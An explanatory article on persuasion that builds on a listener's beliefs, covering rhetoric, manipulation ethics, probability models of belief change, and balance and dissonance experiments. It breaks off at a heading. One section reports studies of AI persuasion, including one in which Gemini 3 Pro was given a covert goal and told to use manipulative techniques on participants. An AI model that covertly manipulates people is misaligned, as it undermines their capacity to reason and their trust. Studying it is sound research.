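# Persuasion through a listener's existing beliefs, and the evidence on AI systems that attempt it

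## What persuasion is and what counts as fit with a listener's beliefs

Persuasion is influence that aims to change what a person believes or does. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) uses the word in this broad sense, which covers both a doctor's explanation and a guilt trip. Philosophers have written about persuasion since ancient Greece, psychologists have long run experiments on it, and researchers now also test whether AI systems can do it. An old and recurring observation in this work is that people accept a new claim more readily when it agrees with something they already hold. Fit is how closely the claim agrees with the listener's beliefs, values, likes or identity.

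Suppose Ruth wants her neighbour Daniel to support a lower speed limit on their street. Daniel thinks most of the traffic comes from drivers avoiding the traffic lights on the main road. Ruth points out that a lower limit would make the detour slower than waiting at the lights, so those drivers would stay away. Her claim follows from a belief he already holds. She could instead talk about his eight-year-old daughter, who wants to walk to school alone. Daniel cares a great deal about her independence, so the claim would serve one of his values or motives, and the source of the traffic would hardly matter. Or she could remind him that he signed last year's petition for a pedestrian crossing, which makes supporting the speed limit consistent with a past commitment. Ruth may also get further than a stranger would with any of these arguments because she is a liked or similar speaker. Daniel likes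 her, and she also has a child at the school.

These kinds of fit give Daniel different things to reason with. If he is right about the detour, his belief is evidence that traffic will fall. His daughter's independence is a good reason to want the limit, but it isn't evidence about traffic. The petition records what he thought last year, when he may have been wrong. Ruth's charm is irrelevant to traffic, but her being a parent at the same school might be relevant if it means she knows the road. A real conversation usually mixes these kinds of fit, so an experimenter who wants to know which one persuaded the listener has to vary one and hold the others constant.

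A belief is how likely a person thinks a statement is to be true, for instance that a lower speed limit would cut traffic. An attitude is how favourably a person regards an object, policy or person, such as the lower limit. A belief can change while the attitude stays the same. For example, Ruth may convince Daniel that traffic would fall, but he may still oppose the limit because he drives to work and is always late. Daniel's prior belief is what he believed before Ruth spoke to him.

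Aristotle put accepted premises at the centre of his account of public speaking. In *Rhetoric*, he warns that arguments from premises people do not generally believe will not persuade them, so the speaker should start from what the audience already accepts and connect it to the conclusion. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle's Rhetoric*, he thought that even a speaker with exact knowledge could not teach a large and partly hostile audience from expert principles, and that many public questions allow no exact knowledge anyway. He therefore did not regard starting from the audience's beliefs as a trick. He also counted the speaker's apparent trustworthiness as a separate means of persuasion, and thought it strongest where opinion is divided and nothing else decides the matter.

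### Honest and manipulative uses of a held belief

Manipulation is persuasion that deliberately bypasses or weakens the listener's capacity to reason. Akbulut and colleagues contrast it with rational persuasion, in which the speaker is open about the goal and the listener can examine and reject the reasons. Coercion differs from both because it takes options away. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that the boundary of manipulation is disputed. Philosophers have defined manipulation as bypassing reason, as trickery or as pressure, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) lists counterexamples to each account. For example, most people would call nagging manipulative, even though it doesn't hide anything or trick anyone.

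An appeal to what the listener already believes can fall on either side of the border, and it may be impossible to tell which from the words alone. In one version of the earlier argument about the detour, Ruth shares Daniel's belief about where the traffic comes from. In another, she has read the council's traffic count and knows that nearly all the cars belong to residents, but she makes the same argument word for word because his mistake is useful to her.

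The argumentation theorists Frans van Eemeren and Rob Grootendorst have a test that separates the two versions, described in detail in *Sincere and Insincere Arguing* (Dalla Rosa and Mancini, 2024). Under this test, a speaker must expect the listener to accept the premises and to accept that they support the conclusion. She must also find the premises, the conclusion and the step between them acceptable herself; otherwise she is attempting to manipulate. Dalla Rosa and Mancini would still say that the second Ruth is arguing, though insincerely, because she makes the same assertions with the same aim of convincing him.

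Sincerity does not settle every case, though. Suppose everything Ruth says is true and she believes it, but she also knows that the bus company would respond to the new limit by dropping the stop at the end of the road. She keeps quiet because she thinks the stop is trivial and expects Daniel to give its loss too much weight. Breakey (2023), in *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?*, calls this rational manipulation: a sincere persuader withholds a true fact because the listener might count it against her thesis, and the listener has no compelling reason to expect the omission. He objects that the method fails a "sunlight test" because it cannot work with the listener's understanding and consent. But he accepts that a persuader who runs out of time has done nothing wrong by leading with her best points, and that people who listen to a salesperson or a politician know they are hearing one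 side.

The sincerity test looks too strict in one case. Ruth might say, "I don't care about house prices, but you do, and quiet streets sell for more." She argues from a value she does not share and deceives nobody. The legal scholar Micah Schwartzman defends a political version of this against the objection that it is insincere. In this practice, which John Rawls called "reasoning from conjecture", citizens argue from within a worldview that is not their own. Whether the speaker conceals her own view seems to matter more here than whether she shares the premise. But concealment can't be all that matters, because Ruth could also pressure Daniel without hiding anything. She can mention the petition as a fair reminder, or she can bring it up in front of six neighbours until he gives in.

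### Language models, prompts and post-training

A large language model (LLM) is an AI system trained to produce text, such as the ones behind today's chatbots. Developers first train the model on a huge amount of text, from which it learns patterns of language and a great deal about the world. According to Bengio and colleagues, this stage, called pre-training, produces a base model. Developers then refine the base model in post-training by training it further on chosen examples, or by rewarding outputs that human raters prefer and penalising the rest. A prompt is the text the model receives when someone uses it. It includes the user's message and often instructions from whoever runs the service, which the user may never see.

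A developer can make a model more persuasive through its prompt or through post-training. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, prompted some chatbots only to "Be as persuasive as you can" and told others to tell stories, appeal to moral values or supply facts. For one form of post-training, they built a second model that predicted how far each possible reply would shift the listener's opinion. The chatbot produced at least 12 candidate replies at every turn and sent the one with the highest prediction. Either method can fit replies to a listener's beliefs, because a prompt can describe the listener and training can reward whatever listeners with certain views respond to.

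The sincerity test is hard to apply to an LLM because it is unclear whether the model believes its premises in the sense the test requires. Akbulut and colleagues avoid this problem by examining the model's conduct. They gave Google's Gemini 3 Pro a covert goal, explicitly instructed it to use manipulative techniques in some conversations but not others, and counted the manipulative cues in its text. They separately measured whether participants changed their beliefs or behaviour. Across nine studies with 10,101 people, more frequent cues were not consistently associated with more success, so a count of manipulative cues is a poor measure of persuasion.

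### How researchers express the size of an effect

Many of the AI experiments ask people to rate their opinion on a scale from 0 to 100, where 100 might mean complete agreement. The persuasive effect is the difference in mean opinion afterwards between the people the experimenters tried to persuade and a control group. If the first group ends at 62 and the control group at 54, the effect is 8 points (some researchers call these "percentage points"). Experimenters need the control group because people's answers change even when nobody tries to persuade them. The effect is an average, so 8 points could mean that everyone moved by 8 or that one person in ten moved by 80.

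How persuasive a chatbot appears also depends on what the control group did. Hackenburg and colleagues gave their control group no persuasive conversation, while Akbulut and colleagues had theirs read information cards that already favoured one side. If the cards persuade anybody, the same chatbot will appear less persuasive in the second design than in the first.

Psychologists more often report a correlation, written r, which runs from −1 to 1 and describes how closely two things go together. Suppose 100 people read a message written to fit them, another 100 read a different message, and half of the 200 end up in favour. An r of .20 then means 60 supporters in the first group and 40 in the second. Squaring r gives the share of the variation in one measure that the other accounts for, which is 4% in this example. McDermott (2016) cites an average correlation of .53 between intending to do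 something and doing it, or 28% of the variation.

Cohen's d is the difference between two group means divided by the standard deviation, the typical spread of individual scores. If opinions on a 0–100 scale have a standard deviation of 25, a gap of 5 points between the groups is a d of 0.2. By the usual rule of thumb, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large, so McDermott describes a change in intention of d = 0.66 as medium-to-large. On the same scale, that would be about 16 points. For two groups of equal size, an r of .20 corresponds to a d of roughly 0.41, or 10 points here. These conversions depend on the spread of opinion in the sample, and they don't correct for differences between studies' control groups.

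A confidence interval shows how precisely a study has estimated a number. If researchers repeated a study many times and computed a 95% interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true value. An effect of 8 points with an interval from 6 to 10 is fairly well measured. With a quarter as many participants, the interval would be about twice as wide, from 4 to 12. When an interval includes zero, the data are compatible with no effect.

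### Two claims that need different comparisons

To test whether AI persuades, researchers compare people who talked to a chatbot with people who did not. That comparison cannot show whether the AI persuades because its arguments fit the listener's beliefs. A chatbot might persuade Daniel by building on his belief about the detour, or by giving him fifteen facts about braking distances that he had never heard, and his score would rise either way.

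A test for fit compares the same chatbot with and without information about the listener. Giving the chatbot that information so that it can adapt what it says is called personalization, and the difference between the two results is the personalization gain. Suppose the control group ends at 50, people who talked with the uninformed chatbot at 58, and people who talked with the informed one at 59. The informed chatbot has a persuasive effect of 9 points, but personalization contributed only 1 of them, so the total effect is very little evidence about fit. These proportions are plausible. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated the gain at 0.43 points (95% interval 0.22 to 0.64), although Bengio and colleagues also cite studies with gains of around 3.

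Studies of messages by human writers also differ in what they compare a matched message with. *Appealing to motivation to change attitudes, intentions, and behavior* (Joyal-Desmarais, Scharmer and Madzelan, 2022) defines message matching as designing and distributing messages so that their features align with characteristics of the audience, and reports an average effect of r = .20 for matching to motives. Joyal-Desmarais (2025) points out that most studies compare a matched message with a "mismatch", a label that covers very different things. Conservatives in the comparison group might read a politically neutral appeal, or an appeal to liberal values that puts them off. A generic message is written without information about the recipient, while an actively mismatched message conflicts with the recipient's motives or values. If readers of the matched, generic and actively mismatched versions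 end with scores of 60, 57 and 52, a researcher can report a benefit of 3 points over the generic message or 8 over the mismatched one, and 5 of those 8 points come from the harm the mismatched message did.

Personalization also differs from fit. Information about a listener may be too crude to produce fit. In Kellogg Insight's *Is AI Mastering the Art of Persuasion?* (2026), the marketing researcher Jake Teeny gives the example of an advertiser who sends a commercial for a fantasy film to a science-fiction fan who can't stand dragons and elves. He expects information about a person's values and preferences to work better than demographic data such as age. A chatbot with no prior information about a listener can still achieve fit by responding to what he says. The conversations that Hackenburg and colleagues studied lasted seven turns on average, long enough for Daniel to explain about the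 main road and the lights. Their personalization gain measures only what the extra information added to such a conversation, so the total contribution of fit could be larger.

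## How a belief a person already holds can support a new claim

Ruth's argument about the detour depends on Daniel's existing belief that most of the traffic comes from drivers avoiding the lights. In 1960 the psychologist William McGuire proposed a way to work out how much a belief like that contributes. He wrote the argument as a syllogism: A; if A, then C; therefore C. Here A is Daniel's belief, and C is the new claim that a lower limit would cut traffic. People are seldom certain of a premise, so McGuire used probabilities between 0 and 1 instead of true and false.

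Daniel might also accept C for reasons that have nothing to do with the lights. The psychologists Wyer and Goldberg extended McGuire's work in 1970 with a term for those other reasons. Wyer and Albarracin (2005), in *Belief formation, organization, and change*, give the resulting formula:

P(C) = P(C|A) × P(A) + P(C|not A) × P(not A)

P(A) is how likely Daniel thinks A is. P(C|A), read "C given A", is how likely he would think C if he were sure of A, and P(C|not A) is how likely he would think C if he were sure A was false. The formula is the law of total probability. The psychological hypothesis is that people's beliefs approximately follow it.

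Suppose Daniel would give C a probability of 0.2 if he were wrong about the lights (A), and only 0.4 if he were right, because he hasn't thought about how a lower limit would affect the detour. Ruth explains that the lower limit would make the detour slower than waiting, which raises the 0.4 to 0.7. If Daniel is 90% sure of A, his belief in C rises from (0.4 × 0.9) + (0.2 × 0.1) = 0.38 to (0.7 × 0.9) + (0.2 × 0.1) = 0.65. Another neighbour, who gives A a probability of only 0.2, finds the same explanation just as good, but his belief in C rises only from 0.24 to 0.30.

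The general result comes from subtracting the "before" line from the "after" line. Ruth's explanation changes neither P(A) nor P(C|not A), so the part of the formula about A being false cancels out:

gain in P(C) = P(A) × change in P(C|A)

For Daniel this is 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27, and for the neighbour 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06.

Ruth could instead give the neighbour evidence for A, such as a count of cars turning off the main road. His belief in C would then rise by the change in P(A) times the difference between P(C|A) and P(C|not A). If the count raised his belief in A from 0.2 to 0.9 before he had heard her explanation, his belief in C would rise by 0.14. After the explanation, it would rise by 0.35, because evidence for a premise has more effect on a listener who can see what follows from it.

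The same arithmetic shows when knowing the listener helps. Suppose a persuader has two arguments, each of which would raise the relevant conditional belief by 0.3. Half the audience holds the first argument's premise at 0.9 and the second's at 0.2, and the other half holds them the other way round. A persuader who knows which half each listener belongs to can raise belief in the claim by 0.27 for everyone. One who doesn't know raises it by 0.165 on average, so the information adds about 0.1. But if the whole audience holds one of the premises at 0.9, both persuaders will use that argument and the information adds nothing, even though the argument works through a belief the listeners already had.

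*The Proposition-Probability Model of Argument Structure and Message Acceptance* (Areni, 2002) applies the formula to advertising. In one example, a telephone company promised greater savings because it was an online company with lower overheads. The reader has to believe both the facts about the company and the unstated rule that companies with lower overheads charge less. Areni offers two predictions for testing. He expects such an argument to have little effect on readers who can already accept or reject the claim for reasons of their own. He also proposes that an advertiser should state a plausible rule outright and leave an implausible one for the reader to fill in.

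A change in belief must still lead to a change in attitude. The psychologist Martin Fishbein suggested that an attitude is the sum of how good or bad each consequence would be, multiplied by how likely it seems. If Daniel rates less traffic at +3 and a slower drive to work at −2, and thinks the slower drive 90% likely, Ruth's explanation moves his attitude from −0.66 to +0.15, while the neighbour stays firmly against the limit.

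### Experiments on linked beliefs

If the formula is right, a message that persuades someone of a premise should also change their belief in a conclusion that follows from it, even if the message never mentions that conclusion. McGuire gave students messages arguing for a premise and found that their belief in the unmentioned conclusion also changed, though by less than strict logic required.

Wyer (1970), in *Quantitative prediction of belief and opinion change*, tested whether the laws of probability predict how much a belief changes when a related belief does. He made up nine situations, each involving an event A and a related event B. Forty-nine undergraduates read each description in two parts, the first meant to make A seem unlikely and the second to make it seem likelier, and estimated the probabilities after each part. The laws of probability accurately predicted both how strongly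 the students believed B and how much that belief changed, and did so better than McGuire's 1960 model.

The formula also requires people to multiply their beliefs rather than add them, so a premise should matter more when the conclusion depends on it more heavily. In *Functional measurement methodology applied to a subjective probability model of cognitive functioning* (1975), Wyer had 54 undergraduates estimate whether a hypothetical person had some attribute. He varied what they learned about how common a certain gene was and how often people without the gene had the attribute. Their beliefs about the gene and their conditional beliefs combined multiplicatively, as the formula requires.

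Wyer and Albarracin report that predictions in this line of work are typically within half a point on a 0–10 scale, or 0.05 in probability. That is good for a psychological formula with no constants fitted to the data. This accuracy held for invented genes, events in stories and possible real-world events. But an error of 0.05 is nearly as large as the neighbour's whole gain of 0.06, so the formula is more useful for predicting big shifts than small ones.

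McGuire also thought that people hold inconsistent beliefs mainly because they never consider them side by side. Daniel might say 0.9 for A, 0.7 for C given A and 0.2 for C given not A, but put C at 0.4 when the formula gives 0.65. If Ruth asks him for all four numbers, he may notice the mismatch and revise something, even though she has given him no new information. McGuire called this the Socratic effect. Rosen and Wyer tested it in 1972 by asking people about linked propositions in two sessions a week apart, and the answers were more consistent in the second session.

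Later experiments found limits to the Socratic effect. Henninger and Wyer (1976) found it only when the questionnaire asked about the conclusion before the premises. When the premises came first, the answers were already consistent in the first session and didn't improve. Wyer and Albarracin suggest that people find it easier to adjust a conclusion to fit their premises than the reverse, so someone who has just stated the premises can adjust the conclusion on the spot. They also cite Norenzayan and Kim (2000), who found the effect among Westerners but not Asians.

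A belief can support a new claim only if it comes to mind. William and Claire McGuire asked people what occurred to them when they considered a possible event, such as a rise in ticket prices for university sports. More than 65% of the responses were reasons why the event might happen or consequences it might have. People tend to use the first relevant thing they think of without searching for more. A persuader can therefore have some effect just by reminding a listener of a belief, and this may happen in long conversations.

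Reminders may also make later persuasion harder. In McGuire's research, people who had read an attack on one of their beliefs resisted later attacks better, even when the new arguments were different. He thought the first attack had alerted them to a weakness and given them practice in arguing back. Wyer and Albarracin offer another explanation, that people made their related beliefs more consistent after the first attack, which made those beliefs harder to change.

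### Reasoning backwards from a rejected claim

The link between A and C can also work against the persuader. Suppose the council tries the lower limit for six months and traffic doesn't fall at all. Daniel now knows that C is false, and if C was supposed to follow from A, he has a reason to doubt A. Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in light of new information, gives the size of the revision:

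P(A|not C) = P(not C|A) × P(A) ÷ P(not C)

With Daniel's numbers after Ruth's explanation, this is 0.3 × 0.9 ÷ 0.35, so his belief that the drivers are avoiding the lights falls from 0.90 to 0.77. Without her explanation, P(C|A) would still be 0.4, and his belief would have fallen only to 0.87. If her argument had raised P(C|A) to 0.95, it would have fallen to 0.36. The more strongly an argument connects the two beliefs, the more confidence in the old one falls when the new one turns out to be false.

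The same thing can happen without a trial. A listener who finds C absurd from the start may take a tight argument from A to C as a reason to abandon A. Logicians call this inference modus tollens: if A then C; not C; therefore not A. Ohlsson and Robin, in *The Power of Negative Thinking*, studied records of people thinking aloud and found that logically untrained people used it spontaneously to reduce an idea to absurdity and to eliminate alternatives.

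Daniel could instead keep his belief about the lights and decide that Ruth was wrong about how drivers choose a route. Logic rules out accepting all of these claims together, but it doesn't determine which one he should reject. If premises are as hard to shift as Henninger and Wyer's results suggest, real listeners may revise A by less than Bayes' theorem prescribes.

### Networks of beliefs and rational polarization

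Most beliefs are connected to more than one other belief. A Bayesian network represents a set of beliefs as a diagram, with a point for each proposition and arrows showing which probabilities depend directly on which others. The arrows never form a loop. Some points represent background assumptions, for instance about whether a source is honest, which affect what a new piece of evidence means.

Suppose Ruth and Daniel disagree about whether their street is dangerous for children. Both start at 0.5. They then learn that no car has hit a child there in ten years. Ruth is 90% sure that parents keep their children away from dangerous streets. Daniel gives that only 10% and thinks parents let their children out regardless. They agree on everything else, including how likely ten years without an accident would be in each case:

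| | Street is dangerous | Street is safe |
|---|---|---|
| Parents keep children off dangerous streets | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Parents let children out regardless | 0.2 | 0.6 |

Ruth puts the chance of a clean record at (0.9 × 0.9) + (0.1 × 0.2) = 0.83 on a dangerous street and 0.6 on a safe one. For her, the record is evidence of danger, and her belief in danger rises to 0.83 ÷ (0.83 + 0.6) = 0.58. Daniel puts the chance of a clean record on a dangerous street at 0.27, so his belief in danger falls to 0.31. Both have applied Bayes' theorem correctly to the same fact, but their beliefs have moved in opposite directions.

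This is rational polarization, in which shared evidence increases disagreement although nobody reasons badly. Jern, Chang and Kemp (2014) showed that several kinds of Bayesian network allow it, although some theorems seem to forbid it. For example, Blackwell and Dubins proved in 1962 that two Bayesians who don't rule out each other's possibilities will eventually agree in their predictions if they observe the same endless stream of evidence. Nobody meets that last condition, and Ruth and Daniel have only one fact.

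Freeborn, Alikhani and Sicilia (2026), in *Change My View*, use the idea to explain how Americans responded when Christine Blasey Ford and Brett Kavanaugh testified to the US Senate in September 2018. Before the testimony, 42% of Americans in one poll were unsure whom to believe. Days later, only 22% were unsure, 73% of Democrats believed Ford and 74% of Republicans believed Kavanaugh. Rational polarization could produce these figures, but so could partisans rejecting unwelcome testimony, and the polls don't show which happened.

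If different background assumptions cause the disagreement, more evidence may not help, and Freeborn and colleagues argue that a persuader has to bring those assumptions closer together first. Their formal model has three points in a chain, E → M → P. E is the evidence, M is a background assumption such as "the source is reliable", and P is the claim in dispute. Two people agree on how likely P is if M is true and if M is false, but one starts out with more confidence in M. Once both have seen E, the gap between them on P is:

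gap on P = [P(P|M) − P(P|not M)] × gap on M

By Wyer and Goldberg's formula, if a claim P is more probable when a premise M is true than when it is false, then of two people who see the same evidence, the one who starts with more confidence in M ends with more confidence in P. Suppose M is that the source is reliable, and P has a probability of 0.9 if M is true and 0.3 if it is false. Suppose also that the evidence is four times as likely to appear if the source is reliable. If one person starts at 0.8 on M and the other at 0.2, the evidence moves them to 0.94 and 0.50 on M, which puts them at 0.86 and 0.60 on P. If the second person had started at 0.5 on M instead, he would have ended at 0.78 on P, and the gap between them on P would have been 0.08 instead of 0.26.

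Freeborn and colleagues write that the two people in their model share P(M|E), but then the two would agree about M after seeing the evidence and there would be no gap to explain. The derivation works if they instead share P(E|M) and P(E|not M). Freeborn and colleagues also call the reduction proportional, but in the example, halving the initial gap on M removes about two thirds of the final gap on P. More seriously, the chain can't reproduce the polarization that motivates it, because the same evidence always moves both people in the same direction. They can move apart only if the background assumption changes whether the evidence counts for or against the claim, as it did for Ruth and Daniel.

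The gap between two people's views can also shrink without the listener being persuaded. Freeborn and colleagues interpret a concession as a move that narrows the gap on M, and report that concessions are associated with changes of mind in online debates. But if Ruth concedes a point to Daniel, the gap shrinks because her stated view moves, while his beliefs stay the same. To persuade him, the concession has to affect him too, for example by making him think she is fair-minded and worth listening to. Freeborn and colleagues include a similar step in their account of empathy, in which a listener who feels understood becomes less suspicious of the speaker.

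Persuasion also does not always require agreement on the assumptions first. Ruth could set aside the question about parents and measure the speed of the cars. If the average is well above the limit, Daniel can accept that as evidence of danger whatever he thinks other parents do. Choosing evidence that both sides interpret the same way is often easier than changing someone's background assumptions, and closer to what Aristotle advised.

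### Objections to the probability account

People depart from Bayesian reasoning, and some of their errors are systematic. If a claim depends on three independent steps, each with a probability of 0.8, the probability that all three hold is only 0.51. Areni predicts that listeners will fail to multiply the probabilities and so will believe the claim more strongly than their own premises justify. If so, a long argument made of plausible steps would persuade people more than it should.

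A belief can also support a claim without the person doing anything like a calculation. Bodenhausen and Wyer (1985) had people read the transcript of an assault case. Readers were more likely to think the defendant guilty if he was named Carlos Ramirez than if his name was nondescript, and this effect was the same whatever the evidence in the transcript. Wyer and Albarracin explain it using implicational molecules, which are sets of propositions that a person stores as a unit. When most of the propositions in a set seem to apply, the person infers the rest. For example, someone who thinks that bad things happen to bad people may infer from a stranger's misfortune that he did something wrong, even though the belief doesn't imply this.

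Wyer has replied that deviations from the laws of probability may be temporary inconsistencies, which look like random error because nobody can predict which ones a person will have. The Socratic effect makes this reply testable, because temporary inconsistencies should shrink once people notice them, and they did shrink in Rosen and Wyer's experiment. Without that test, the reply could be used to explain away almost any result. It is weaker for groups that don't show the effect, and it doesn't explain errors that all go in one direction.

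Conditional beliefs are also hard to measure. "How likely is C if A is false?" is a strange question to ask someone who is sure of A, and many people may invent an answer. They may then choose their other answers to match, so the questionnaire creates some of the consistency it is supposed to detect. Henninger and Wyer's finding about question order gives reason to worry about this. Wyer's gene experiment is less exposed to this problem because he controlled the information behind each belief and could check whether the estimates changed in the right pattern.

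Finally, the formula describes coherent beliefs without showing how they became coherent. Daniel might accept the speed limit because he likes Ruth, and only afterwards decide that her reasoning about the detour was sound. His numbers would fit the formula even though his belief about the lights played no part in persuading him. Wyer's 1970 experiment partly answers this objection, because he changed students' belief in A and found that their belief in B changed accordingly. But the students had acquired their belief in A minutes earlier, from a story he had written. A stronger test would measure how firmly people hold a belief they have had for years, randomly assign some of them to receive an argument that builds on it, and check whether the argument was most persuasive to those who held the belief most firmly.

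## Consistency, liking and similarity: theories and laboratory tests

Daniel might come to support the lower speed limit because he likes Ruth, without thinking much about her argument. In the probability account, a belief supports a new claim by making it more likely to be true. Several psychologists in the 1940s and 1950s assumed instead that people want their attitudes to agree with one another, whether or not one is evidence for another.

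### Balance and congruity

In 1946 the psychologist Fritz Heider described a triangle made up of a person, someone else, and a thing that both have feelings about. If these are Daniel, Ruth and the speed limit, the triangle's three relations are how Daniel feels about Ruth, how he feels about the speed limit, and how he thinks Ruth feels about it. Each relation is either positive or negative. Under Heider's sign rule, the triangle is balanced if the product of the three signs is positive and unbalanced if it is negative.

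Daniel likes Ruth (+), dislikes the limit (−) and knows that she supports it (+). The product of the three signs is negative. Heider thought people find this unpleasant and try to restore balance, which Daniel can do by changing any one of the signs. He can come to support the limit, stop liking Ruth, or decide that she doesn't really want it. Ruth wants only the first, and the rule doesn't predict which he will choose. If he had disliked her all along, her support for the limit would have given him no reason to change anything.

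The early evidence was suggestive but limited. Zajonc (1960), in *The Concepts of Balance, Congruity, and Dissonance*, describes an experiment by Jordan in which people rated imaginary unbalanced situations as somewhat less pleasant than balanced ones. Newcomb asked students about President Truman's dismissal of General MacArthur in 1951. Among Truman's supporters, 48 said their closest friends agreed with them and none said their friends disagreed. Among his opponents, the numbers were 34 and 2. But people may choose friends who agree with them, or just assume that their friends do. In a more direct experiment by Burdick and Burnes, people who liked the experimenter tended to move towards his opinions, and people who disliked him tended to move away from them.

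Other results contradict the rule. Harburg and Price asked students how they would want someone they strongly disliked to feel about a good friend of theirs. Balance requires dislike, but only 24% wanted that, while 39% wanted the person to like their friend. Zajonc suggests that these students were concerned for their friend's welfare. Leon Festinger once jokingly asked whether he had to like chicken feed, since he liked chicken and chickens liked chicken feed. As the joke illustrates, the signs leave out people's reasons for liking things. If Ruth wants less traffic because she works nights and sleeps during the day, Daniel can be very fond of her and see no reason to share her view.

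Osgood and Tannenbaum (1955), in *The Principle of Congruity in the Prediction of Attitude Change*, replaced the signs with ratings from −3 to +3, which let them predict how much each attitude would change. If a speaker endorses something, the listener's attitudes are fully congruent when he rates the speaker and the thing equally; if the speaker condemns it, they are fully congruent when the two ratings are equal and opposite.

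Suppose Daniel rates Ruth +3 and the speed limit −1, and she endorses the limit. The ratings are 4 points apart. Osgood and Tannenbaum assumed that extreme attitudes are harder to move, so they divided the change between the two ratings in inverse proportion to how extreme each one is. If *s* is the rating of the speaker, *c* is the rating of the claim, and vertical bars mean "ignore the minus sign", then:

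change in *c* = |*s*| ÷ (|*s*| + |*c*|) × (*s* − *c*) = ¾ × 4 = +3

change in *s* = |*c*| ÷ (|*s*| + |*c*|) × (*c* − *s*) = ¼ × (−4) = −1

Daniel's rating of the limit rises from −1 to +2, and his rating of Ruth falls from +3 to +2. The less extreme rating has moved three times as far, but Ruth has lost some of Daniel's goodwill by succeeding. If he had rated her only +1, both ratings would have settled at 0. She would have lost the same 1 point but raised his rating of the limit by only 1.

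The formula has some odd consequences. In one of Osgood and Tannenbaum's examples, Bulgaria, rated −1, comes out in favour of thought control, rated −3. Both settle at −2.5, so thought control becomes slightly more appealing after an endorsement from a country the listener dislikes. They acknowledged that this was unexpected.

The calculation also assumes that the listener believes the speaker really made the endorsement. Few Americans in 1955 would have believed a report that President Eisenhower was sponsoring communism, so Osgood and Tannenbaum added a correction for disbelief. Disbelief grows at an increasing rate as the incongruity grows, and it reduces the change in both attitudes until, at its maximum, neither changes. There is no disbelief when either rating is neutral or when a liked speaker praises a liked thing. If disbelief halved the changes in Ruth's case, the limit would settle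 at +0.5 and Ruth at +2.5. The correction probably matters more for newspaper reports than for conversations, since Daniel can hear for himself what Ruth thinks.

Tannenbaum tested the theory on 405 college students. They rated three sources (labour leaders, the *Chicago Tribune* and Senator Robert Taft) and three topics (legalised gambling, abstract art and accelerated college programmes). Later they read realistic newspaper clippings in which the sources praised or attacked the topics. When a source they liked praised something they disliked, they came to like the thing more and the source less, as predicted. Zajonc reports that the theory also correctly predicted the direction of the other changes, and predicted their size fairly accurately. But the theory's formula treats mild approval and passionate endorsement alike. In a later thesis, McEwen found that its predictions about the topic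 were more accurate when the intensity of the message matched the intensity of the attitude.

The advantage of a good source can also fade. In 1951 Hovland and Weiss gave Yale students identical articles under different names. One article, on atomic submarines, carried the name of either the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer or *Pravda*, the Soviet newspaper. Students who trusted the source didn't learn any more facts, but they changed their minds more often. The net share of cases in which opinion moved towards the article was 23.0% for trusted sources and 6.6% for distrusted ones. Four weeks later, the first figure had dropped by 10.7 points and the second had risen by 7.4, so the trusted sources no longer had any advantage. Hovland and Weiss suspected that people had stopped connecting the content with its source. A later experiment by Kelman and Hovland found that how long the change lasted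 depended on whether people still made that connection. Someone who persuades by being liked or trusted may therefore need the listener to keep them in mind.

### Dissonance and commitment

Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance (1957) is more general because it covers any two of a person's thoughts, including those about their own conduct. Two thoughts are dissonant if, considering only those two, the opposite of one would follow from the other. For example, "I told someone this was fun" is dissonant with "this was boring". Festinger held that dissonance is uncomfortable and that people try to reduce it. Since they can't undo what they have said or done, they may change what they think instead. Commitment therefore matters in persuasion, because a listener who has acted in favour of a position has a reason to start believing it.

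Festinger and Carlsmith published the best-known test of dissonance theory in 1959. Students spent an hour on very dull tasks, such as turning pegs a quarter turn at a time. The experimenter then offered some of them $1, and others $20, to tell the next participant that the tasks were enjoyable. Afterwards everyone rated how enjoyable the tasks had been, from −5 to +5. There were only 20 students in each group. The average rating was −0.45 among students who had told nobody, −0.05 among those paid $20, and +1.35 among those paid $1. If a reward simply made the experience more pleasant, the students paid $20 should have rated the tasks higher than those paid $1. Festinger argued that $20 was a good enough reason to lie and $1 wasn't, so the students paid $1 reduced the dissonance by deciding that the tasks had been quite interesting.

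Later experimenters usually varied choice instead of money. In these "induced-compliance" experiments, people write an essay against their own view after the experimenter either stresses that they are free to refuse or just tells them to write it. People who feel free to refuse can't blame the experimenter, so they should feel more dissonance and change their attitudes more. Two meta-analyses found average effects of d = 0.81 and d = 0.51.

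Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024), in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, repeated the experiment in 39 laboratories in 19 countries with 4,898 people. Two groups of students wrote arguments for an unpopular university policy, usually higher tuition fees. The researchers told one group that taking part was entirely up to them and simply instructed the other to write. A third group, also free to refuse, suggested topics for future committees instead. The first group felt freer to decline than the second (6.50 against 4.44 on a nine-point scale), but the emphasis on choice made no difference to their attitudes (d = −0.03, 95% interval from −0.10 to 0.04).

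Arguing for the policy did make a difference, as students in the first group ended up more favourable to it than those who had written about something else (d = 0.26, 0.18 to 0.34). Dissonance could explain this even if choice played no role, since students who argued against their own view did feel more conflicted. But among those who had chosen to write the essay, the most conflicted ended up least favourable, which is hard to reconcile with discomfort driving the change. Vaidis and colleagues also consider a simpler explanation, that the students persuaded themselves by spending a few minutes thinking of reasons. If so, the result supports the familiar advice that persuaders should get listeners to produce the arguments themselves.

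Critics replied that the group without a choice had rated its freedom at about the middle of the scale, so these students may have felt free enough to experience dissonance too. Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024), in *When Replication Fails*, answer that in nine earlier studies the corresponding group had felt even freer, and the researchers had still interpreted their results as support for dissonance. They also examined about a hundred earlier experiments of this type, which averaged about 17 people per condition. None was preregistered, which would have required publishing the plan of analysis in advance, and none had the roughly 86 people per group needed for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of d = 0.43. Small studies mostly reach significance when they overestimate the effect, so if journals preferred significant results, the averages of 0.81 and 0.51 are probably too high.

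The result from Sleegers and colleagues undermines the claim that making people feel they chose freely reliably leads them to change their attitudes to match what they did. The researchers do not think they have disproved dissonance theory, because they tested only one type of experiment.

#### The foot in the door

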